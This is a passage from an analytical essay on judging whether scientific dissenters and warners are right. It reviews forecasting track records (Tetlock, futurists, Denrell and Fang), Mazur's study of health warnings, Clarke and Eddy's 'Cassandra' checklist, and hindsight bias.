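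Slow feedback seems to explain part of the difference. Christian Doppler proposed in 1842 that motion changes the pitch of a sound and the colour of light, and within three years experimenters had confirmed the effect for sound, in one case with a trumpet on a train. A chance meteorite fall helped Chladni's case two years after he published. Chandrasekhar had to wait decades for good evidence that black holes exist, and Bretz could not reproduce the flood he proposed. Ten cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Alexander judged them by himself, mostly from short biographies. The list's compiler disputed his findings.

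The audit is a useful check on stories of persecution, but it cannot show how often dissenters are right, because the list includes no one who faced long rejection and was wrong.

Medicine differs because a trial can test an accepted belief directly. In *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of them, or 40 percent, the practice was either no better than a simpler or older alternative or worse than it. Another 138 articles supported the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

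This does not mean that 40 percent of medical practice is wrong, because researchers are more likely to test a treatment when somebody already doubts it, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. Prasad's figure also does not contradict Vickers's claim, since doctors can widely adopt a treatment even if fewer than 95 percent of them would call its benefit a scientific fact. It does show that ordinary professional agreement can be much less reliable than the agreement Vickers has in mind. Even doctors who see patients every day rarely see what would have happened to them without the treatment.

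### How memory distorts a list

Historians remember vindicated dissenters far better than refuted ones, and some invented numbers show how much this can distort a success rate. Suppose that out of 1,000 dissents 50 were vindicated, so the true base rate is 5 percent. If historians remember 60 percent of the vindicated dissents and 2 percent of the refuted ones, their list will contain 30 successes and 19 failures, a success rate of 61 percent. In terms of odds, memory has multiplied the true figure by 60/2, or 30:

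50:950 × 30 = 30:19

One could reverse the calculation to recover the true rate, but only by knowing how many refuted dissents everyone has forgotten.

The compilers' purposes also distort the counts. The European Environment Agency collected missed warnings and drew lessons in favour of acting earlier. The critics whose books supplied most of the 88 cases collected false alarms, often to argue against regulation. The list of mavericks was meant to show that scientists are closed-minded, and Vickers wrote his book to defend science against sceptics. Even if all of them described their cases accurately, adding the lists together would not cancel the distortions, because the total would depend on how many cases each compiler collected.

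### What an unbiased count would need

The main requirement for these counts is a list of cases chosen without regard to how they turned out. Researchers can make one by taking every warning in a fixed set of newspapers, journals or official files during a given period, as the sociologist Allan Mazur did for health warnings from the middle of the twentieth century. Peterson and colleagues used a similar method for papers on global cooling, and Hausfather and colleagues for temperature projections.

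The researchers would then have to define each core claim before looking up the outcome. Several judges should reach verdicts separately, preferably without knowing which result the organisers hoped for, and publish how often they disagreed. They should keep undecided cases in the total, report a range, and treat warnings that people acted on as a separate group.

To count overturned consensuses, researchers would also have to search textbooks and journals from every country where the subject was studied, since a search of American geology alone would have made fixed continents look like a worldwide consensus. It would be especially informative to list beliefs that scientists settled on before anyone could directly observe what the beliefs described, and then see what new instruments showed. Durham University's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* gives continental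 drift as an example. To yield a rate, the list would also have to include every case in which the instruments proved the scientists wrong.

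## Scored long-range forecasts and the record of forecasters who stand apart

Another way to avoid choosing cases by their outcomes is to collect forecasts first and score them later. Researchers then have to wait for the results, so few such studies use forecasts of more than five years. Longer-range forecasts mostly have to come from old books and articles, and the people who score those disagree about what counts as a correct forecast.

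### Tetlock's political experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking professional commentators and advisers on politics and economics to put probabilities on future events. Eventually 284 took part. They forecast outcomes such as changes of leader, policy shifts and economic growth, mostly one to five years ahead, both in and outside their own specialities.

Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Specialists struggled to do better than well-informed people from other fields. On many questions they had trouble beating a simple rule that assumes events will keep happening as often as they have in the past. Accuracy fell as forecasts reached further ahead. Dan Luu, a software engineer who has reviewed several forecasting records, quotes Tetlock's later statement that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out".

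Tetlock did not find that experts predict no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, though people often cite his book as proof of this. The main study had no data on whether anyone can forecast more than five years ahead.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock also put some longer-range questions to two small groups, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test explosion. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible secessions and border changes. Fifteen of the participants were specialists in nuclear proliferation and nine in border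 disputes.

The main measure was the Brier score:

(f − x)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules. The first always predicts no change. The second gives every candidate the same probability, equal to the share of candidates that changed. The second rule has an unfair advantage because nobody could have known that share in advance.

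| Question and horizon | Share that changed | Always "no change" | Actual share | Generalists | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
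| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The proliferation specialists clearly beat both rules and the generalists at 10 and 25 years. They had given an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that did become declared nuclear powers within 25 years, compared with 52 percent from the generalists. They also raised fewer false alarms. When a specialist put the chance above 50 percent, the event did not happen 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for generalists. Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the danger their careers depended on, but the specialists exaggerated it less than the generalists did.

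Specialists in border disputes did no better than generalists. One possible reason is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody has equally firm principles for predicting when a province will secede. This fits the record of the old temperature projections, which relied on physics already tested in laboratories. But Tetlock and colleagues offered this explanation after seeing the results, and they say it still needs testing.

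The proliferation result also depends on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, two of which count twice because both groups forecast them. The specialists kept their lead when the comparison covered only actual cases of proliferation, so the lead did not come only from ruling out unlikely countries such as Sweden. But Tetlock and colleagues had picked slow-moving questions to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the questions as easy and the period as placid. The scores are good evidence that some experts can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but they are not a reliable guide to how often experts can do so.

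### Why a quiet 25 years hardly tests a warning of nuclear war

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Over 25 years the proliferation specialists put it at 11 percent on average and the others at 18 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists got the better score, but the likelihood ratio in favour of their estimate is only

(1 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.18) = 1.09

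Both groups thought peace was much more likely than war, so the peace that followed is weak evidence of which group judged the danger better. Even if the true risk had been 5 percent a year, the chance of 25 years without nuclear war would have been 0.95^25, or about 28 percent. If a war had broken out before 2007, the specialists' average score would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, and the same forecasts would now look complacent.

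Tetlock and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of catastrophes with the logarithmic rule instead of the Brier score. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gave an event a probability of f scores −ln(f) if it happens. If a disaster happens, someone who gave it 1 percent scores 4.6, twice as bad as the 2.3 for someone who gave it 10 percent. Their Brier scores would be much closer, at 0.98 and 0.81. The logarithmic rule therefore gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a small risk, but it can't make up for the lack of outcomes to score.

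Argument does not seem to make up for slow feedback. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and generalists with strong forecasting records discuss threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more worried at the start, and neither side changed the other's estimates much.

### What counts as a hit

Other researchers have looked for forecasts that are already old enough to score. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 survey that Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the American grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, explains why this is difficult. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge, and for others the necessary data no longer exist. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. There is usually no baseline, such as a simple rule or another person's answer to the same question, so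 a judge can't tell whether a correct forecast was hard to make. Even a precise forecast can be hard to score. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the real figure was about 6.1 billion. A judge has to decide whether a forecast that was off by about 4 percent counts as correct.

In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research tried to score the predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, had commissioned the work and chosen the writers because they were famous for their stories, so their fame did not depend on having predicted well. Arb's researchers searched about a third of the writers' non-fiction and marked each prediction right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most of the predictions had no clear date, and the researchers usually gave those the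 writer's average time horizon.

Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. His percentages exclude the middle category. The last column gives the percentages with those predictions counted as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, middle category left out | Share right, middle category counted as wrong |
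| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein wrote in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that medicine would conquer it, so a reader who remembered only the first prediction would think he had foresight.

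In Arb's report on the project, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) concludes that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky is more encouraged. He argues that if novelists guessing casually could get nearly half of their predictions right, people who work carefully should be able to say something useful about the distant future. He had a stake in the answer because he was defending his own long-range forecasts about AI.

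Luu found far lower accuracy in a different group, futurists taken from a list on Wikipedia. He counted a prediction as right only if it had come true as written. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 percent and the consultant Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Several others had made predictions too vague to score.

Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86 percent accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and adding 12 that were off by a year or two. Even a single set of ratings can give very different results depending on how it is summarized. Volunteers rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, and about 12 percent of all their ratings were "true." But when Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105, or about 3 percent, came out as true.

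Scoring near misses strictly lowers the writers' scores by only 3 to 9 percentage points, so it can't explain most of the gap between Luu's results and Arb's. Luu also refused to score statements that something "may well" happen, or that an existing trend would become somewhat more important. Arb had marked some of these easy predictions as clearly right, so excluding them lowers a score. Luu accepts that the three writers would still do much better than his futurists, so part of the difference must come from the forecasters themselves. Kurzweil, for instance, expected rapid exponential growth in almost every technology, and his few hits were mostly unremarkable, such as the widespread use of cochlear implants.

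Judges also disagree when they use the same rules on the same text. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model apply Arb's scoring to one of Asimov's articles. The model and Arb's human judges gave the same mark to 7 of the 10 predictions that both found, and the model's marks were generally harsher.

None of these percentages is a base rate for long-range forecasts in general, because each depends on how difficult the predictions were. Luu's comparison group shows how easy it can be to get a high score. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. Luu expects him to lose a pending bet about global temperature. His record is good evidence that people who bet on dramatic changes are often wrong, but Caplan chooses which of them to bet against.

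Forecasts with a low hit rate can also be useful if the forecaster admits that the rate is low. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed technologies that they thought very likely to arrive by the end of the century, and later judges found about 45 percent of the forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser (2016) examined that scoring in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. He took the two men to be claiming 90 to 95 percent confidence and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replies that overconfident forecasters can still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. He is right that overconfidence and poor predictions are separate faults, but anyone deciding whether to act on such a forecast needs to know that its chance of being right is about 45 percent, not 95.

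### One spectacular hit

Dissenters often ask for trust because they were once right when everybody else was wrong. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) tested how well such successes indicate overall accuracy. They used three years of forecasts of interest rates, inflation and similar figures that economists gave to the Wall Street Journal. They defined an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average forecast, and compared each economist's record on extreme outcomes with their overall accuracy.

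*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that economists who had correctly called more extreme outcomes were less accurate in general. The one with the most correct extreme calls, six, had by far the worst overall record, while the most accurate stayed close to the conventional view. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* cites Sung Won Sohn, who correctly predicted high inflation when most of his colleagues expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

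NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* describes the likely reason some forecasters correctly predict extreme outcomes. Such outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. People who overreact to a single striking fact predict them often, and some of those predictions come true.

An invented example shows how this can make a success misleading. Suppose that inflation jumps in one quarter out of 20, and that 10 of 100 forecasters are bold and 90 are cautious. The bold ones predict a jump 30 percent of the time when one is coming and 25 percent of the time when it is not. For the cautious ones the figures are 2 percent and 0.5 percent. The likelihood ratio for boldness, given a correct call, is 30/2, or 15, so the odds that a person who called the jump is bold are

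10:90 × 15 = 150:90

A forecaster who gives a correct warning has about a 62 percent chance of being bold, although only a tenth of all forecasters are. Over 20 quarters, a bold forecaster averages 0.3 correct warnings and 4.75 false ones. Only about 6 percent of bold forecasters' warnings are right, hardly better than the 5 percent expected from warning at random. Cautious forecasters are right in about 17 percent of their warnings, but they give so few that hardly anyone notices.

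The result depends on the rate of false alarms. If the bold forecasters had predicted a jump in only 3 percent of the quiet quarters, about a third of their warnings would have been right, and they would be worth listening to. Because a successful call looks the same in both cases, an outsider trying to tell luck from skill needs to know how many jumps the same person predicted that never came.

A contributor to the website Daily Speculations objected that three years of data, from 2002 to 2005, were too few and that the measure of accuracy was unfamiliar. The period is short, and bold forecasters might have scored better in a decade with more shocks. But Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments, and it follows from their mathematical model of forecasting.

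Forecasting skill exists, and a long record can reveal it. In the Good Judgment Project, a tournament Tetlock helped run, thousands of volunteers answered many short-range questions about world events. Their accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with their accuracy in the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. If success had been mostly luck, the correlation would have been near zero.

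### How far this applies to scientific dissent

In the 25-year study, the group's average forecast was more accurate than most members' own forecasts, and averaging helped most with the longest-range forecasts. Anyone who departs from a well-informed group's average forecast is therefore more likely to lose accuracy than to gain it, at least on political questions.

Arb's scores for the science-fiction writers are less discouraging. Its judges rated how far each prediction went beyond what people expected at the time. Of the 62 predictions given either of the two highest ratings, 25 were right (40 percent), compared with 45 percent of the rest. Asimov and Clarke got just over half of these highly rated predictions right, while Heinlein got 1 out of 17. The ratings are only a rough measure of dissent, because a prediction could also be rated highly for being oddly detailed.

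Denrell and Fang come closest to measuring dissent itself, because they compared people who answered the same question at the same time. But the economists they studied mostly disagreed about the size of a familiar quantity and learned the result within months. Wegener and Callendar, by contrast, disagreed with other scientists about how the Earth works, and neither lived to see his question settled.

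An economist who issues a forecast every quarter soon has a record of false alarms that anyone can count. A scientist who defends one unpopular theory for a whole career has no such record, and the best substitute is a list of the theory's intermediate tests, including the ones it failed.

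## What set vindicated dissent apart

An outsider who cannot count a dissenter's past false alarms can still look for features that are more common in sound dissents than in mistaken ones. The six disputes suggest some candidates, and two books examine other sets of warnings for such features.

### Six disputes and seven features

The entries below describe the early years of each dispute, except that the row on predictions covers everything since.

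| Feature | Continental drift | Ozone depletion | Global warming | Overpopulation | Year 2000 problem | Nuclear winter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known physical mechanism | No | Yes | Yes, but disputed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quantity already measured as moving | No | CFCs yes, ozone no | Claimed, on poor data | Population yes, famine no | Yes, early date errors | No |
| Independent lines of evidence | Yes | Some | Few | Few | Some | Few for the whole claim |
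| Risky prediction that came true | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mixed | Mixed |
| Expertise in the field | Neighbouring field | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Scope for people to adapt | None | Little | Little, for temperature | Large | Large | Uncertain |
| Opponents with a stake | Reputations | Profits | Profits, but only later | Few | Repair budgets | Military policy |
| Verdict | Vindicated | Vindicated | Vindicated | Refuted | Mixed | Unresolved |

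Of the six dissents, three were vindicated, one was refuted, and two are mixed or unresolved. The share vindicated is 75 percent (3 of 4) if the last two are excluded, 50 percent (3 of 6) if they count as failures, and 83 percent (5 of 6) if they count as successes.

None of these figures is a base rate, because people remember these disputes for how they turned out or how much they frightened the public. The figures also depend on which dissenter one chooses. Julian Simon dissented from the alarm about population that many ecologists and officials shared, and food supplies did keep up with population as he expected. If Simon replaced Ehrlich in the count, all four decided dissents would be vindicated. Even if the four decided disputes were a random sample, with three vindicated, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from 19 to 99 percent.

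### Counterexamples

A dissenter can be right without having a correct mechanism, as Wegener was about continental drift, even though the forces he proposed were far too weak to move continents. Nuclear winter has a mechanism, since soot absorbs sunlight, but the question is still undecided. The mechanism of the Year 2000 problem was simple subtraction, which guaranteed errors but left open how much trouble they would cause. A mechanism is most useful when people have tested the whole path from cause to harm, and Molina and Rowland came closest to that.

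A looser version of this test is whether a claim connects to what scientists already accept. In *Scientific Dissent*, Hook uses the biologist Gunther Stent's definition of a premature claim as one that no simple series of logical steps connects to accepted knowledge. Hook thinks scientists are right to reject or ignore premature claims until different evidence supports them, though he grants that some are true. In 1934, for example, Ida Noddack suggested that Enrico Fermi might have split the atomic nucleus. She was right, but other scientists ignored her. The chemist Michael Polanyi defended the scientists who had rejected his own correct theory, because journals that accepted every implausible paper would be swamped by bad ones.

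Checking whether a dissenting claim fits accepted knowledge is a reasonable way to decide which claims to examine, but it is a poor guide to the truth when that knowledge is mistaken. Callendar would have failed this test because meteorologists wrongly believed that water vapour already absorbed the radiation that carbon dioxide absorbs.

Ehrlich had better measurements of his main quantity, population, than Wegener or Callendar had of theirs. But he forecast famine, which also depends on crop yields. A measured trend therefore supports a warning only to the extent that the trend is reliably linked to the harm.

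Independent lines of evidence helped Wegener, because coastlines, rocks, fossils and traces of ice all supported the same conclusion. Three independent findings that each favour a claim by 3 to 1 together favour it by 27 to 1. People can easily confuse this with evidence for separate links in a chain, such as the evidence for nuclear winter. A claim that needs six independent links to hold, each 90 percent likely, is only 53 percent likely (0.9^6). Even good independent evidence may fit more than one theory. Heezen's expanding Earth, for example, also explained why the continents fit together.

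Expertise poorly distinguishes the vindicated dissenters from the mistaken ones. Wegener was a meteorologist and Callendar a steam engineer, while Ehrlich was a trained biologist. Expertise looks more useful in Hook's examples, where several eminent scientists went wrong outside their own fields. The chemist Linus Pauling promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment, but trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit. The molecular biologist Peter Duesberg denied that HIV causes AIDS, even after blood banks began screening for the virus and cases among transfusion recipients fell sharply. Hook cites an estimate that more than 300,000 people died avoidably in South Africa, where the government followed Duesberg's advice. But Martin Fleischmann, a respected electrochemist, announced cold fusion from an electrochemical experiment, and almost nobody could reproduce it.

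All three vindicated dissents eventually had a risky prediction come true, while Ehrlich's prediction failed. This is the most impressive row in the table, but the comparison is partly circular, since a dissent is often judged vindicated because its prediction succeeded. Early results can also mislead. Plass's forecast looked wrong for about twenty years, and official estimates of ozone loss were falling just as the ozone hole opened.

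People also had more scope to adapt to the harm Ehrlich predicted than to the harms the three vindicated dissenters warned of, since farmers could profit by growing more food but few people profit by burning less coal. It is useful to ask whether people have reasons of their own to do what would prevent a predicted harm. This can be hard to judge in advance, as with the Year 2000 problem, where late starters coped much better than officials expected.

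People who dispute a warning often have a stake in the outcome. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited reputable scientists, media experts and politicians to call on if anybody linked their products to a hazard. An outsider should give such people's denials less weight, but shouldn't treat them as evidence that the warning is sound. A manufacturer has the same reason to fight a false warning as a true one, so its opposition has a likelihood ratio close to 1. People who give warnings can also have a stake, as did the consultants who sold Year 2000 repairs.

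### Mazur's 31 health warnings

The most careful attempt to find the marks of a sound warning is *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), by Allan Mazur, an engineer and sociologist at Syracuse University. Mazur used cases that Edward Lawless had collected for a 1977 book. Lawless's team had found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology alarmed part of the public, and studied 45 in detail. The team meant the 45 to be representative but followed no strict rules in choosing them. It left out routine transport accidents, industrial fires, dangers at work and nearly everything to do with government security.

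From this collection, Mazur took 31 health warnings dating from 1948 to 1971. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004) lists asbestos, thalidomide, mercury pollution, X-rays, the contraceptive pill and the artificial sweeteners called cyclamates among their subjects. Fluoridation of drinking water was another. Mazur judged each warning true or false by what scientists learned over roughly the next thirty years. He also coded how it had looked at the start, including who first raised the alarm, what biases its main sponsors had and how the media covered it.

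Eighteen of the warnings proved true and 13 false. As Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book, reports, two marks distinguished them:

- **Source.** Warnings were more often true if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than if they came from a government official or a citizens' group. The difference was more than twofold.
- **Isolation.** Warnings were more often true if they appeared on their own than if the news was already full of other health scares.

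Warnings that journalists or sponsors had worked hard to publicise were as likely to be true as those that got routine coverage. This counts against the common habit of dismissing a warning because its supporters are too keen on publicity.

An invented breakdown that fits the published totals shows how much the source might tell an outsider. Suppose that 13 of 16 warnings from scientific institutions were true (81 percent), compared with 5 of 15 from everyone else (33 percent). The likelihood ratio for a scientific source is then

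(13/18) / (3/13) = 3.1

That ratio is useful but not decisive. If only one warning in 20 is true overall, a warning from a scientific source has about a 14 percent chance of being true. The ratio also depends on a few cases, and would fall to 1.8 if later reviewers decided that three of the 13 true warnings from scientists were false.

Reviewers might well change a few verdicts. Mazur's book was one of the main sources for the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner examined, and they rejected most of those labels. Some of the disagreement comes from definitions, since Hansen and Tickner counted only alarms that had led to government rules. The verdicts may also be biased, because the people who decide thirty years later whether a hazard was real are mostly scientists at recognised institutions, who may be more willing to accept a warning from colleagues.

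Rachel Carson was right that the pesticide DDT harmed wildlife, though she was a writer with some scientific training, not a research scientist at an institution. Her book *Silent Spring* came out in 1962, shortly after a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide. According to *Resources*, controversies like this usually arise at the frontier of research, where even well-informed and disinterested people can be wrong.

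The study also covers only warnings that reached the news. A review in the journal *Choice*, quoted by the bookseller NHBS, noted that nobody had made a comparable study of warnings that were ignored and not hyped but later proved true. Such a study would include dissenters like Callendar, whose 1938 paper caused no public alarm. Mazur's marks therefore apply better to a new health scare than to a long argument among specialists. A scientist reporting routine results from a university may not be dissenting from anyone.

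### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, who had both worked on the US National Security Council, started with disasters that an expert had predicted and looked for what those experts had in common. They call such people Cassandras, after the princess in Greek myth who could see the future but whom nobody believed.

The book covers seven past cases, all of which Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017) calls "accurate visions of looming disasters". They include Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the rise of the Islamic State group, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke describes Ivor van Heerden of Louisiana State University, who modelled storm surges around New Orleans and concluded that the levees could not withstand a hurricane as strong as Katrina, which flooded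 the city in 2005.

Clarke and Eddy used these cases to draw up a checklist, the "Cassandra Coefficient", with 24 factors under four headings. The examples below come from several accounts of the book.

| Heading | Examples of factors |
| --- | --- |
| The warner | Proven expert, relies on data, feels personally responsible, has an off-putting personality |
| The decision makers | Nobody clearly responsible, busy with another agenda, unable to follow the technical argument |
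| The issue | Has never happened before, seems outlandish, is too large to face |
| The critics | Reject the warning without disputing the data, have a personal or professional investment |

There is no formula for combining the factors. Clarke and Eddy rely on an analyst's subjective judgment, as Garber (2017) explains in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, a review in a defence journal.

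It is also unclear what the checklist measures. Shelf Awareness describes it as a way to assess the risk that decision makers will ignore a warning, but in a video for Big Think, Clarke says it can help "tell who's right and who's Chicken Little". Most of the factors about decision makers explain why warnings go unheeded but are little help in judging whether those warnings are true. For example, a busy official with no mathematical training may fail to understand a warning whether it is correct or mistaken.

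Some factors do bear on whether a dissenter is right. Clarke says that a Cassandra is a recognised expert who relies on data, often from a programme the expert runs, and who has typically never predicted a disaster before. According to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, he adds that Cassandras give their data to other experts and invite them to prove it wrong. Inviting refutation is a good sign, but accurate data do not guarantee a correct forecast, as Ehrlich's population figures show. Clarke's description also does not fit every vindicated dissenter, since Callendar was not a recognised expert.

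The book's main weakness is that it has no comparison group of warners who were wrong. Even if all seven past warners relied on data, that feature would barely distinguish them if 90 percent of mistaken warners did so too, since the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.1. The book only briefly discusses failed warnings such as the Year 2000 problem and *The Population Bomb*, according to Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018).

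The reviewer, a professional investor, thinks this matters a good deal in finance. One of the book's Cassandras predicted the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008. But thousands of similarly competent people warn of trouble at some company, and the reviewer sees too little difference between the warnings that come true and those that don't.

The same investor tried the checklist on Madoff and found that it would have given the analyst Harry Markopolos's warning fairly low priority, even though Markopolos had gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission six times with evidence of the fraud. By the investor's count, 10 of the 24 factors supported the warning, 8 clearly did not and 6 were unclear. The investor expected Clarke and Eddy to score some factors differently. If careful readers can disagree about a case whose outcome they know, they will probably disagree more about a new one.

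Fukushima offers the kind of comparison the book needed. Many people warned that Japan's tsunami defences were too low, because planners had overlooked evidence of a huge wave in 869. Officials ignored most of them but listened to at least one, and properly protected a nuclear site as a result. The only difference Bayesian Investor could find was that the successful warner was more confident, or perhaps louder. Because all the warnings were correct, comparing them can show what gets officials to listen, but not how correct warnings differ from mistaken ones.

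The second half of the book applies the checklist to seven possible future disasters: pandemics, rising seas, nuclear winter, asteroid impacts, artificial intelligence, networked devices and genetic modification. For AI, the candidate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI far more intelligent than people could wipe out humanity unless its designers give it suitable values from the start. In a commentary published with the book, Clarke and Eddy ask whether he is "a modern-day Cassandra" but do not answer. Yudkowsky told them that superintelligence might be five, forty or sixty years away and that nobody could know which.

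These seven warnings may be better evidence than the past cases, because Clarke and Eddy chose them before knowing the outcomes. One has come true in a broad sense, since the Covid-19 pandemic began less than three years after the book appeared. But health agencies had long expected another pandemic, so the warning was hardly a dissent. The sea-level warning will be a harder test. Following the climate scientist James Hansen, Clarke told an MIT audience that the sea could rise 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. A rise of 6 metres between 2017 and 2075 would average about 10 centimetres a year. The sea now rises about half a centimetre a year. Hansen expects the rise to accelerate, so tide gauges and satellites should show well before 2075 whether he is right.

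### Too many features for the number of cases

With enough features to choose from, some will separate a handful of cases by luck. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with the truth, and each of the four decided disputes has it or lacks it as if by the toss of a coin. There are 16 equally likely patterns, and in two of them the feature puts the three vindicated dissents on one side and Ehrlich on the other. The chance of a perfect separation is therefore 1 in 8. For seven unrelated features of this kind, the chance that at least one separates the cases perfectly is

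1 − (7/8)^7 = 0.61

If 24 features, the number on Clarke and Eddy's list, were all meaningless, the chance that at least one would perfectly separate the decided cases is 96 percent. Two features in the table of six disputes, a successful prediction and scope to adapt, separate the decided cases. Seven meaningless features would produce two or more perfect separations about one time in five, so the pattern is weak evidence by itself. The case for taking these two features seriously rests mostly on the reasons for expecting them to matter.

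Mazur's 31 cases are a much better basis for comparison, but he too tested the marks of vindicated dissent on the same cases in which he looked for them. The usual remedy is to test them on a second set of cases, and warnings from the 1970s and 1980s are now old enough to provide one.

### Hindsight

Anyone who judges old disputes already knows how they ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how that knowledge affects judgment (Fischhoff 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the original paper). Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account had four possible outcomes. One group was not told the outcome, while four other groups each read that a different outcome had occurred. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

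In all 24 comparisons, people who had been told of an outcome thought it more likely than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. For example, students who were told no outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Most of the reported outcomes were false, so the students could not have been recalling real history.

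Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students told that the British had won rated this fact 5.8, and those told that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. A historian who picks out the features of a vindicated dissent judges relevance in much the same way. Wegener's matching fossils now seem central and his Greenland measurements minor, but a geologist in 1926 didn't know the outcome and couldn't use it to judge which evidence mattered.

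In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, but they could not fully do so. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of this experiment and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the successful one, with 890 participants, and found a moderately large effect. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a small average effect when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failure, from 2024, has a very similar title and summary, so it may describe the same data.

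The size of the effect in these short passages is therefore uncertain, but there is other evidence for the bias. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the original paper, reports that later researchers found it in many experiments and real-world settings, including medical diagnosis and court cases. Warning people about it has no discernible effect. Helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might work better. For old scientific disputes, that would mean giving evaluators only documents written before the outcome, preferably about dissents obscure enough that the evaluators do not know how they ended.

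### Marks an outsider could have read in time

A mark is useful for judging a new dissent only if people can see it before the outcome.

| Mark | When people could read it | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source and isolation of a warning | At the first news report | Mazur tested them only on health scares |
| Expertise and stakes | At the start | Both sides may have them |
| Mechanism and independent evidence | At the start | Judging them takes technical knowledge |
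| A measured trend | At the start, with good instruments | The trend may not lead to the harm |
| Scope to adapt | Partly at the start | Nobody knows how fast people will respond |
| A successful risky prediction | Years or decades later | It may arrive too late to act on |
| Officials wrongly ignored the warning | Only after the outcome | It assumes that the warning was right |

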